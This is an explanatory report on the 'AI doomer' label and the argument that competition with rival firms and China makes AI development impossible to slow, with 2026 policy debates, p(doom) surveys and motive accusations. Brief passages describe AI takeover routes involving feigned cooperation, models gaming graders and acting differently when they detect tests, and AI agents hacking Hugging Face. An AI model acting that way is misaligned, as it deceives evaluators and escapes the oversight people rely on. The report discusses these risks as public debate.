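# The "AI doomer" label and the argument that competition makes AI development inevitable

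## What is the argument that AI cannot be slowed because of competition?

"AI doomer" is a label, usually a hostile one, for someone who thinks artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Many people given the label want AI development to slow down or pause. A common reply is that delay is useless because a rival company or a rival country (usually China) would build the technology anyway and take the lead. This competition argument is influential in Washington. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) find it in the White House's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", and in statements by politicians of both parties.

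The companies in question are the frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models. In late 2026 the main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The best-known Chinese ones are Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They sell access to their models and increasingly use each generation to help build the next, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The gap between the two countries is small. In October the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's new model had scored 55 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. By 3 December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the Moonshot model 93 days behind the best closed models, which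 their makers do not let others download.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for systems that could automate most of what people do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists Meta and Alibaba among the large companies that explicitly aim to build AGI or superintelligence. In September 2026, after a meeting with executives of the main American companies, President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the official name for all AI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). This report uses the term only in its technical sense.

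Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans among the abilities that could help cause it. Amadori and colleagues describe routes ranging from a takeover by a single system, which cooperates until it is strong enough, to a gradual handover of economic and political functions that leaves people with little to decide.

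### The argument in five steps

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the dangers of AI seriously, but he made this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was "probably inevitable" once humanity had invented the transistor. He argued that others would build it nearly as fast if one company held back, and that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies held back. He saw no way to make those countries stop.

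With the premises that speakers tend to leave unsaid, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone will build advanced AI.
2. If we slow down, a rival will not.
3. Whoever leads gains a large and lasting advantage.
4. A rival's lead, above all an authoritarian state's, would be worse than the danger of building fast.
5. No agreement to slow down together would hold.

So we should not slow down. The sections that follow test these steps against the evidence.

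The steps depend on one another. Someone is certain to build advanced AI only if no agreement could bind everyone able to build it, so a reason to doubt the fifth step is also a reason to doubt the first. And a rival's refusal to slow down matters much less if leads do not last.

The argument for a lasting advantage, which Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, is that once AI does most of the work of AI research, each advance speeds up the next, and even a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. Anthropic once took a similar view of its own market, predicting in a pitch deck that Amadori and colleagues quote that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later cycles. Those models now exist and Moonshot is about three months behind them, though the later cycles are still to come. Arbel and Tokson think the prediction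 will keep failing, because knowledge about AI leaks quickly and the competition has no end point.

The fourth step compares two dangers, and people usually assert the result without arguing for it. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered AI into a range of military systems on the ground that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people want of it. The choice depends on how much hurrying changes each danger. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that hurrying would cut the chance of a lasting Chinese lead from 30% to 20% and raise the chance of loss of control from 5% to 8%. Because the first change is ten points and the second is three, hurrying is worthwhile only if a lasting Chinese lead would be at least three-tenths as bad as loss of control. Someone who expects loss of control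 to end in extinction will probably say that a Chinese lead is nowhere near that bad. The ratio doesn't matter to people who think hurrying adds no danger at all, and they will favor hurrying regardless.

### A prediction, a conditional and a recommendation

The argument combines a prediction ("It will be built"), a conditional ("If we stop, they win") and a recommendation ("so we should hurry"). People tend to treat these as one thought in conversation, but a person can accept the first two and reject the last.

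The same fear of a rival is compatible with quite different advice about how fast to develop AI. After making the competition argument in January, Amodei recommended withholding chips and chipmaking equipment from autocracies. This would give democracies a buffer of a few years, part of which they could spend on building more carefully. He called this a path to "slight moderation". By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still described stopping or pausing as "infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not get there first.

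The gap between conditional and recommendation shows up from the other side too. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, grants that the developers say they are racing and are plainly going fast. She denies that going fast is clearly good for them, even if they care only about themselves. Mateusz, who wrote on the subject for the research group Convergence Analysis, makes a related point about countries. The United States could finish a race stronger than China and still be worse off than if nobody had raced. In his account the case for racing contains four separate claims:

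- An AI that would let a superpower dominate the world is possible.
- It would be good for the United States to have it first.
- The United States can get it soon enough to justify the cost.
- Racing remains the best bet even after rivals react.

Debate usually goes straight to the last of these, he says, and treats the other three as background.

In the strict sense, "inevitable" means that advanced AI will arrive whatever any company or country decides. If no one can change what arrives, when it arrives, or who controls it, then urging speed is as pointless as urging delay. A senator who wants lighter rules so that America can win evidently believes that rules affect the outcome.

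Most people who call advanced AI inevitable probably mean something weaker, that someone will build it sooner or later. The competition argument needs only this weaker claim, which is coherent because a country's choices might determine who builds advanced AI first but not whether anyone does. But the claim leaves open when and how people will build AI, so a slowdown might still give safety research more time, and rules could still change the way they build it. Amodei himself wrote in November that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he rejected the comparison to a dice roll with fixed odds. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) trusts Amodei with very little but agrees with him that the future of AI isn't fixed, arguing that technology follows money and regulation changes where the money is.

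One weakness of the claim that a rival will build AI if we don't is that it treats the rival's pace as fixed. Arbel and Tokson argue that each country's hurry looks like a threat to the other and gives it a reason to hurry too, so believing in a race helps create one. If they are right, the rival's pace depends partly on what our own country does first.

### Rival companies and rival states

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. People apply the competition argument to both, but it works differently in each.

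Applied to companies, the argument is that if Anthropic slows down, OpenAI will take its customers. This pressure is real, but American developers share a government, and a single law could slow all of them at once. Part of the obstacle is legal, because competitors who agree to hold back may violate antitrust law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Amodei asked Washington for a waiver for this reason. The fourth step of the argument also looks weaker here. It is hard to see why Google leading instead of OpenAI would be bad enough to justify risking loss of control to prevent it, unless one of them is much more careless than the other. Anthropic was founded on roughly the idea that such differences in care matter. Amodei's theory is that a careful company near the front can push the others toward better practices, though he concedes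 that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

No government has authority over both the United States and China, so each would need a way to verify that the other was keeping any agreement between them. The fifth step of the argument is strongest on this point. The argument also draws on fear of an "authoritarian" rival. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

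When someone proposes restricting AI companies, people often respond with the argument about competition between countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that one peril of regulation was that China or somebody else would make faster progress. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that America would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, and also that AI companies can regulate themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites Reuters for Johnson's remarks. The Chinese experts it quotes see little difference between the Americans who want to slow down and those who oppose a moratorium, since both want to contain China and keep the United States ahead. They are right that Amodei wants to keep the United States ahead, since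 he wants to keep the controls on chip exports as well as slow down.

### Safety rules, a slowdown and a pause

People use the competition argument against three kinds of proposal, which would reduce a lead over competitors by very different amounts. Safety rules require measures such as testing, reporting or outside audits, but don't limit the rate of progress. A slowdown, which its 2026 advocates call "pacing", deliberately reduces the rate at which AI capabilities improve. A pause temporarily stops all development of more capable models.

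A rough calculation shows how the last two differ. Suppose the leader is 93 days ahead and its rival continues at full speed. If the leader pauses alone, it loses its lead in 93 days. If it slows alone to half speed, the lead lasts 186 days. If both slow equally, the rival never catches up. These figures ignore copying. The rival would catch up sooner if it learns from the leader's models, but later if it depends on copying them to maintain its speed.

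Safety rules would set a country back in the race far less than a pause or a slowdown would, yet much of the competition argument's political use has been against such rules. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle" developers with European-style regulation. A technology trade group used the race to defend a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. (Its supporters also called that ban a moratorium, so the word can mean a halt to AI or a halt to rules about AI.) Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety measures affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. His reply does not defend a pause against the competition argument, and it is not clear that it does much to defend a slowdown.

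Some replies also address a different proposal from the one made. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. Johnson's remark about a moratorium came within days, though Amodei had not called for one. Elliot Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, did criticize the slowdown itself.

### How the label and the argument work together

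On 13 September 2026 reporters asked Trump about the call for a slowdown. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He also said that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen". Bhagyashree Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that his allies similarly dismiss the warnings as overblown or self-serving.

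Trump did not use the word "doomer" in those remarks, but he dismissed the people who warn about AI, which is the label's usual purpose. The label discredits the person so that others can ignore the warning. The competition argument makes the warning seem useless even to someone who believes it is sound. A listener who resists one may still accept the other. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January Amodei distanced himself from a "doomerism" whose language he found "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". By September he was complaining that Anthropic was itself accused of doomerism for supporting regulation.

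The label also supports the argument's fourth step. If the people who fear loss of control are cranks, then building fast adds hardly any danger, and almost any rival's lead is worse. Anyone who accepts the label can reach that conclusion without weighing the two dangers.

This is hard to reconcile with the third step, though. A lead in AI can bring lasting dominance only if AI soon becomes enormously powerful. Amadori and colleagues point out that people who expect dominance and people who expect extinction largely agree on how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether its makers will be able to control it. Anyone who tells Americans that the winner will rule the world has therefore accepted most of what the doomers believe about the technology, and still has to explain why its makers would be able to control it.

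## Who is called an AI doomer, and what do these people believe?

People use "AI doomer" for both researchers who think humanity will probably survive AI and writers who think it almost certainly won't. The label is used this loosely partly because "doomer" originally meant someone who had given up.

### From peak oil to AI

The word was rare until 2005, when members of an internet forum about peak oil took it up. Peak oil is the point at which world oil production begins to fall for good, and some members expected civilization to collapse with it. That February, one member invited the others to sort the forum's best-known posters into optimists, moderates and doomers. Doomers were those who thought it was all over for the human race. In *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006), a blogger warned readers against the "dogma of PO doomerism". People in the movement already disliked the label. In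 *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism* (2009), Big Gav shared an article by Toby Hemenway, who wrote that they "chafe at the label of doomer" but admitted that many had "an apocalyptic bent".

A doomer in this sense believed that nothing could be done. When one forum member claimed the title in March 2005, another disagreed, arguing that nobody who thought all effort was futile would write a book and hundreds of posts. By that test, hardly anyone now called an "AI doomer" would qualify.

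People later applied "doomer", in its fatalist sense, to climate pessimists. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker that people could no longer avert a climate catastrophe, and commentary on his essay brought the word to a general audience. The climate scientist Michael Mann complained that such "doomist" writing leads to the same inaction as denying climate change. The mocking sense came from the message board 4chan, where in September 2018 users began posting a cartoon of the Doomer, a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had "simply stopped trying". He was one of several caricatures whose names played on "boomer".

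It is not clear who first applied the word "doomer" to AI, but people who worried about AI were already using the word "doom". The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", meaning a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, in an online comment in May 2009. The magazine article *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (2025) dates the mainstream arrival of the doomers themselves, rather than the word, to 2022. By the summer of 2023, "doomer" was common enough that people in AI safety were arguing about whether to drop it. Newspapers began using "p(doom)" that same year, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported another surge of questions about it in September 2026.

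Most people who say "doomer" use it to describe someone else. In TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*, the technology ethicist Brian Green traces much of the usage to "effective accelerationists", an online movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. He calls the word "a group signifier", meaning that it shows which side the speaker is on. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who has studied AI safety circles around San Francisco, told the same outlet that he had never heard anyone there call themselves a doomer. Some people in those circles do, however, use the word without hostility, as shorthand for a cluster of views.

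### From plausible to nearly certain

The mildest view that gets people called doomers is that extinction from AI is plausible enough to justify precautions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, holds at least this view. In September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote in a post that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was more than 10% (reproduced in Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). His reason was that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to find one. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a chance of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

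Someone can hold this view and still expect humanity to survive. The case for precautions then rests on the size of the possible loss. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, not counting people not yet born. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), hundreds of prominent people signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". The signatories included Altman and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the broadest use of "doomer" covers them too.

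Paul Christiano thinks a catastrophe is a good deal more likely than that. He helped invent the standard method of training AI models from human feedback, founded the Alignment Research Center, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In September he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). On 9 November he opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the American military.

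Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He puts it near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*). In an interview, he also gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If a takeover within a year would require AI that powerful, the two one-year figures imply about a 30% chance that its arrival would lead to a takeover within that year.

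One of his reasons is that training rewards models for scoring well, which is not the same as helping people. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that models are learning to game the grading. Another is that testing may not catch this. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reported Christiano saying in Toronto that AI systems can detect a test and already adjust their behavior to what they infer the evaluator wants. He told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

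An AI takeover need not kill everyone, but reports tend not to distinguish takeover from extinction. Wells put "AI will probably kill most of us" under his headline, but in the opening passage Wells quotes, Christiano called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die. Similarly, lists of p(doom) figures show Christiano's 2023 estimate of about 50%, which was the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of extinction at only about 20%.

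Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers grow AI systems through training and so cannot choose the goals the systems end up with. It also argues that a superintelligence with even slightly different goals from those intended would have its own uses for the resources people need to live, and that humanity would not get a second try. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction can still be avoided, and they campaign for an international ban.

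Part of their reasoning is common among people outside this group. Amadori and colleagues quote an old essay in which Altman thought a dangerous AI was more likely to wipe us out while pursuing some unrelated goal than out of malice. Altman went on to run OpenAI, so accepting this premise does not by itself determine how worried someone will be or what they will do about it.

At the opposite extreme from Yudkowsky, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, puts the risk below 0.01%. These figures are hard to compare because people mean different events, over different periods, on different assumptions. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave two estimates in 2024. His own impression was above 50%, but he lowered it to 10–20% to account for other people's opinions.

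### What researchers say in surveys

The estimates above come from people who volunteered them, and people with striking views volunteer more often. Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has tried to avoid this bias by writing to researchers individually, with an invitation that doesn't mention risk. In September 2026, commentators were still using figures from its 2023 survey. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate it gives as 15%.

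AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different versions of the extinction question. The largest group, 1,321 people, estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats both figures. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

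Another group estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment specifically from people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. This is odd because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so its probability should be no higher than the total. The estimates are evidently rough, and the difference between 5% and 10% means little.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports critics' objection that the question's framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. AI Impacts has a decent answer to the related worry that alarmed researchers were more willing to take part. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and among respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, the median answer was the same, 5%.

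That last result weakens the charge of bias, but it also shows that many of the answers were first guesses. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about the size of the risk, but much better evidence that concern about it is not limited to a few cranks. AI Impacts defends them mainly for that second reason.

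The result has been stable. AI Impacts found the same median for extremely bad outcomes in 2016. In 2022, when 738 researchers answered, the median for extinction or something similar was again at least 5%. The group ran another survey in 2024 and described the results in the FAQ as "coming soon".

Estimates from other samples are very different. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a questionnaire before a meeting on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, so even in this group the typical member thought humanity would probably avoid both. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was around 50%, though *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that these people had chosen to attend.

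*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a few powerful voices in the public debate represent the field, using a survey of more than 4,000 researchers from the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks than benefits. The response rate was 4%, according to AI Impacts. The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still think that AI will probably do more good than harm.

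Researchers have also started to favor restraint. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. Unless researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction have risen a great deal since 2023, many who want to slow or stop development think extinction is unlikely.

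### A probability and a policy in one word

Critics mainly object that "doomer" conflates how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is with what they want done about it. For example, two people could both put the risk of extinction from AI at 10% but want different things done about it.

Alice wants a pause. She believes that the major developers would all keep to it and that researchers would use the time well, which would cut the risk to 4%. She thinks more safety research without a pause would only cut it to 8%, because capabilities would keep advancing faster than safety research.

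Ben wants faster safety research at a leading company. He expects a pause to break down and leave the least careful developers in front, which would raise the risk to 12%. He thinks good research at the company everyone else copies would cut it to 6%.

Each is choosing sensibly given what they believe. They agree about the danger but disagree about whether a pause would hold, which is the fifth step of the competition argument. Calling both doomers hides that disagreement. It also leads people to answer Ben with "China will build it anyway", which is an objection to a pause he hasn't asked for.

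Hubinger and Coxon are a real pair of this kind. Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone, but he stayed at Anthropic, which he believes is "trying its best", while Coxon left because he thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. Christiano's position doesn't fit the stereotype either, because fear of a rival is part of his case for a pause. He wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. As Patel summarizes his argument, China could otherwise steal a superintelligence partway through its development, and slowing down would then be too risky for the American companies even if they saw their models going wrong.

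### Should people stop saying "doomer"?

An early critic of the word had assumed that it meant someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, then asked around at a party and got several other definitions. The critic worried more that the label would become an identity. People should change their estimates of risk as the evidence changes, but that is harder when it means leaving a group. Outsiders had also chosen the name, often to ridicule, and people who feel ridiculed rarely argue well. The critic preferred plain descriptions such as "people who think AI is worth worrying about". Their length might be an advantage if it leads people to discuss arguments instead of the people who make them.

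Rob Bensinger, who has long worked alongside Yudkowsky, proposed a set of names based on p(doom) alone:

| Bensinger's term | p(doom) | Who would fall there |
|---|---|---|
| AGI risk fractionalist | below 2% | LeCun |
| AGI-wary | about 2–20% | the median researcher in 2023 |
| AGI-alarmed | about 20–80% | Christiano, if a takeover counts as doom |
| AGI-grim | above 80% | Yudkowsky |

He suggested separate terms, such as "AGI eventualist", for views on whether and when to build AGI. This would fix the main problem, because Alice and Ben would share a name for their estimate but have different names for their policies. It would do less to make p(doom) precise, since Hubinger's "more than 10%" could still put him in any of the last three rows.

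None of these names has caught on. Defenders of "doomer" reply that people need a short word for a movement with money and a political program, and that no other word is as widely understood. "AI pessimist" also describes critics such as the linguist Emily Bender, who is pessimistic about AI but scorns talk of extinction. "AI safety" covers many people who don't share the fear of extinction, and Yudkowsky's own coinage, "AI notkilleveryoneism", never spread. Some defenders add that social media would divide people into tribes whatever words they used.

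The label's defenders are right that a shared word is useful, but only for saying roughly which group someone belongs to. Anyone answering a particular person still has to find out what that person expects and what they are asking for.

It is plausible that the "AI doomer" label makes listeners dismiss a warning, but this belief rests on how people use the word and on general ideas about name-calling. No experiment appears to have measured the effect. Researchers could easily test it by showing the same warning to two randomly assigned groups, describing its author as an AI doomer to one group and as an AI researcher to the other, and comparing how seriously each group took it.

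## What do the two sides say about each other's motives?

People who call someone an AI doomer often explain that person's worry by saying that they have joined a cult, that a billionaire is paying them, or that their company profits from the alarm. People who urge caution have their own theories about accelerationists' motives. Several of these accusations are partly true, but they prove less than the accusers think.

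### A cult with rich donors

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay that his firm, a16z, published in June 2023 that the movement had "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult", meaning one that expects a sudden transformation of the world and a reward for the faithful. LeCun had already compared "AI doomism" to an apocalyptic religion in a remark that the tech-culture scholar Nirit Weiss-Blatt quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*.

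The comparison with millenarians captures the tone of some warnings, but the belief is different. Millenarians expect to survive the disaster, while Yudkowsky expects to die in it with everyone else. Andreessen suggests that the doomers' reward is to be "acknowledged to have been correct all along", but if Yudkowsky is right, they would not be alive to receive it.

His complaint about evidence is harder to answer. He asks what would falsify the doomers' hypothesis, and how anyone would know that danger was near. Nobody would survive to confirm a prediction of extinction, but people can check forecasts of the events leading up to it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Scott Alexander co-wrote, AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, ridicules that ending and separates belief in doom from the ordinary work of making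 AI safe. If 2030 passes without such a catastrophe, that will count against the scenario, though not much against someone who expects the same thing in 2045.

The cult theory also doesn't easily explain why so many people share the worry. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take imminent superintelligence seriously. They may be wrong, but few of the researchers who gave extinction a 5% chance in the 2023 survey could have belonged to a Californian cult.

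David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, focuses on who funds the groups that warn about AI, and calls their network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, he relied on Weiss-Blatt's map of hundreds of organizations. The map traces much of their funding to a few supporters of effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. Weiss-Blatt named Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, and put their combined spending at more than $1 billion. By September 2026, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts were suggesting that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop", according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), an article about Trump's posts calling the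 warnings a hoax.

Sacks is right that a few donors matter a great deal. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the money that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given away. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Ben Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that safety groups such as Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025. But OpenAI, which is outside the movement, also found Redwood's work useful. When a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyze the breach.

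Sacks's further claim, that this money created the public's distrust of AI, is much weaker. His evidence is a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides what Moskovitz funds. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires focus on. If the donors' money had created the distrust, Americans would presumably worry most about extinction. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) likewise attributes the public anger of 2026 mainly to data centers and jobs.

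A newer version of the charge concerns money made from AI itself. Pirate Wires expects the new AI multimillionaires to give through a small group of organizations close to effective altruism, including Coefficient. This would concentrate the funding further, but it would also complicate the donors' motives, because those with fortunes in AI shares would lose money if a slowdown hurt the companies.

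### Bootleggers, Baptists and frightening products

Andreessen's essay also popularized a phrase from the economics of regulation. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle used laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays to explain why businesses sometimes welcome regulation. Baptists support the laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. Regulators don't mind the laws, since a simple rule is easy to administer.

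In Andreessen's version, as SiliconANGLE (2023) summarized it, the Baptists spread a moral panic about AI and the Bootleggers take advantage of it. He predicted regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they were supposed to restrain. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but he argued that it left them bigger.

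Rules can shut out competitors because much of the cost of complying doesn't depend on a company's size. A hypothetical $10 million annual audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. People who want strong regulation also accept this point. In Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote that the rules Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were then asking for would probably protect the leading companies from start-ups.

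Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its heaviest obligations on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a threshold few start-ups would reach. The companies also don't always favor strict rules. Schneier and Sanders noted that large American firms lobbied in Europe to exempt their general-purpose models from the strictest ones, which would be odd if they expected those rules to help them.

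The charge is stronger against a slowdown that the leading companies arrange among themselves. The antitrust waiver that Amodei requested would let competitors agree to slow down, which a cartel would also like to do. He may have had no other way to coordinate a slowdown, but the similarity to a cartel is a good reason to have someone other than the companies write the terms.

Andreessen stretched Yandle's idea by applying the term "Bootleggers" to researchers and activists who are, in his words, "paid to be doomers". Yandle's bootleggers gain from the law itself, whereas a safety researcher with a grant gains from continued worry whether or not a law passes, and might lose the grant if regulation solved the problem.

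Weiss-Blatt made a similar charge, that activists such as Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris are selling panic. She also accused companies of advertising their products by calling them dangerous. Quoting the journalist Brian Merchant, she argued that a firm selling "fearsome power" need not worry about scaring off customers. Investors and recruits may find a machine that could become superintelligent more attractive than a good autocomplete.

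Advertising is a plausible explanation for some of what chief executives say about AI's dangers, but it doesn't explain Coxon's resignation or the warnings of Yudkowsky, who has no AI model to sell. If the warnings were meant as advertising to the general public, they have gone badly. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that Amodei, Altman and Musk had selfish reasons for backing a slowdown that September, but warn that dismissing the danger for that reason could be catastrophic.

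### The criticism from AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as biased software, surveillance and poor working conditions. Many of them distrust talk of extinction for reasons that have little to do with Andreessen's. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), argues that such talk turns questions about corporate accountability into philosophical puzzles, while software already dictates the movements of Amazon warehouse workers. He also thinks it flatters AI companies by casting the people who build AI as humanity's reluctant guardians, and makes ordinary regulation of their businesses look trivial.

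As evidence that attention has shifted, he cites the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which concentrated on extreme risks, and Biden's order, which emphasized future systems. But the order also covered civil rights and labor, and O'Sullivan acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act regulates present harms while devoting a section to larger risks, which suggests that lawmakers can address both. Schneier and Sanders, who side with the ethics researchers, agree, and add that people who fear a future AI should still demand that today's AI not exploit anyone.

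The division between present and future harms has also become less clear since 2023. AI agents carried out the Hugging Face breach, so research on controlling such agents addresses a present harm as well as a possible future one.

Critics in AI ethics and accelerationists can both use "doomer" for people who fear extinction, because both think the fear is a fantasy. Accelerationists see it as a pretext for regulation, while the ethics critics see it as a distraction from regulation that people need now. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a later manifesto by Andreessen with the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded after Google dismissed her from its AI ethics team. In the manifesto, Andreessen treats markets and growth as the source of everything good. The institute wants to redistribute power to marginalized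 communities and defends their right to refuse a harmful technology even when it works.

Andreessen doesn't regard these critics as allies either. In his 2023 essay, he applies "doomer" to people who worry about hate speech and to those who expect mass unemployment, so his label can also cover an ethics researcher who calls Yudkowsky a doomer.

### Recklessness, profit and China

In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, Chris Hyams (2026) makes most of the usual accusations against accelerationists. Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, calls the claim that any American slowdown would hand the race to China "a self-serving con". He says the loudest advocates of speed have a direct financial interest in it, and that they turned to the argument about China because their older argument, that delay amounts to murder, was losing politically.

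Andreessen answers the charge of recklessness by saying there is nothing to be reckless about. He wrote in 2023 that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. But AI doesn't have to be alive to get out of control, as happened with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Accelerationists openly acknowledge their commercial interest and reply that self-interest is how progress happens. In the manifesto, Andreessen describes markets as the way "we take care of people we don't know". Markets often do work like that, but they work badly when a seller can shift the losses from a failure onto people who never bought the product, and a loss of control over AI would be an extreme case.

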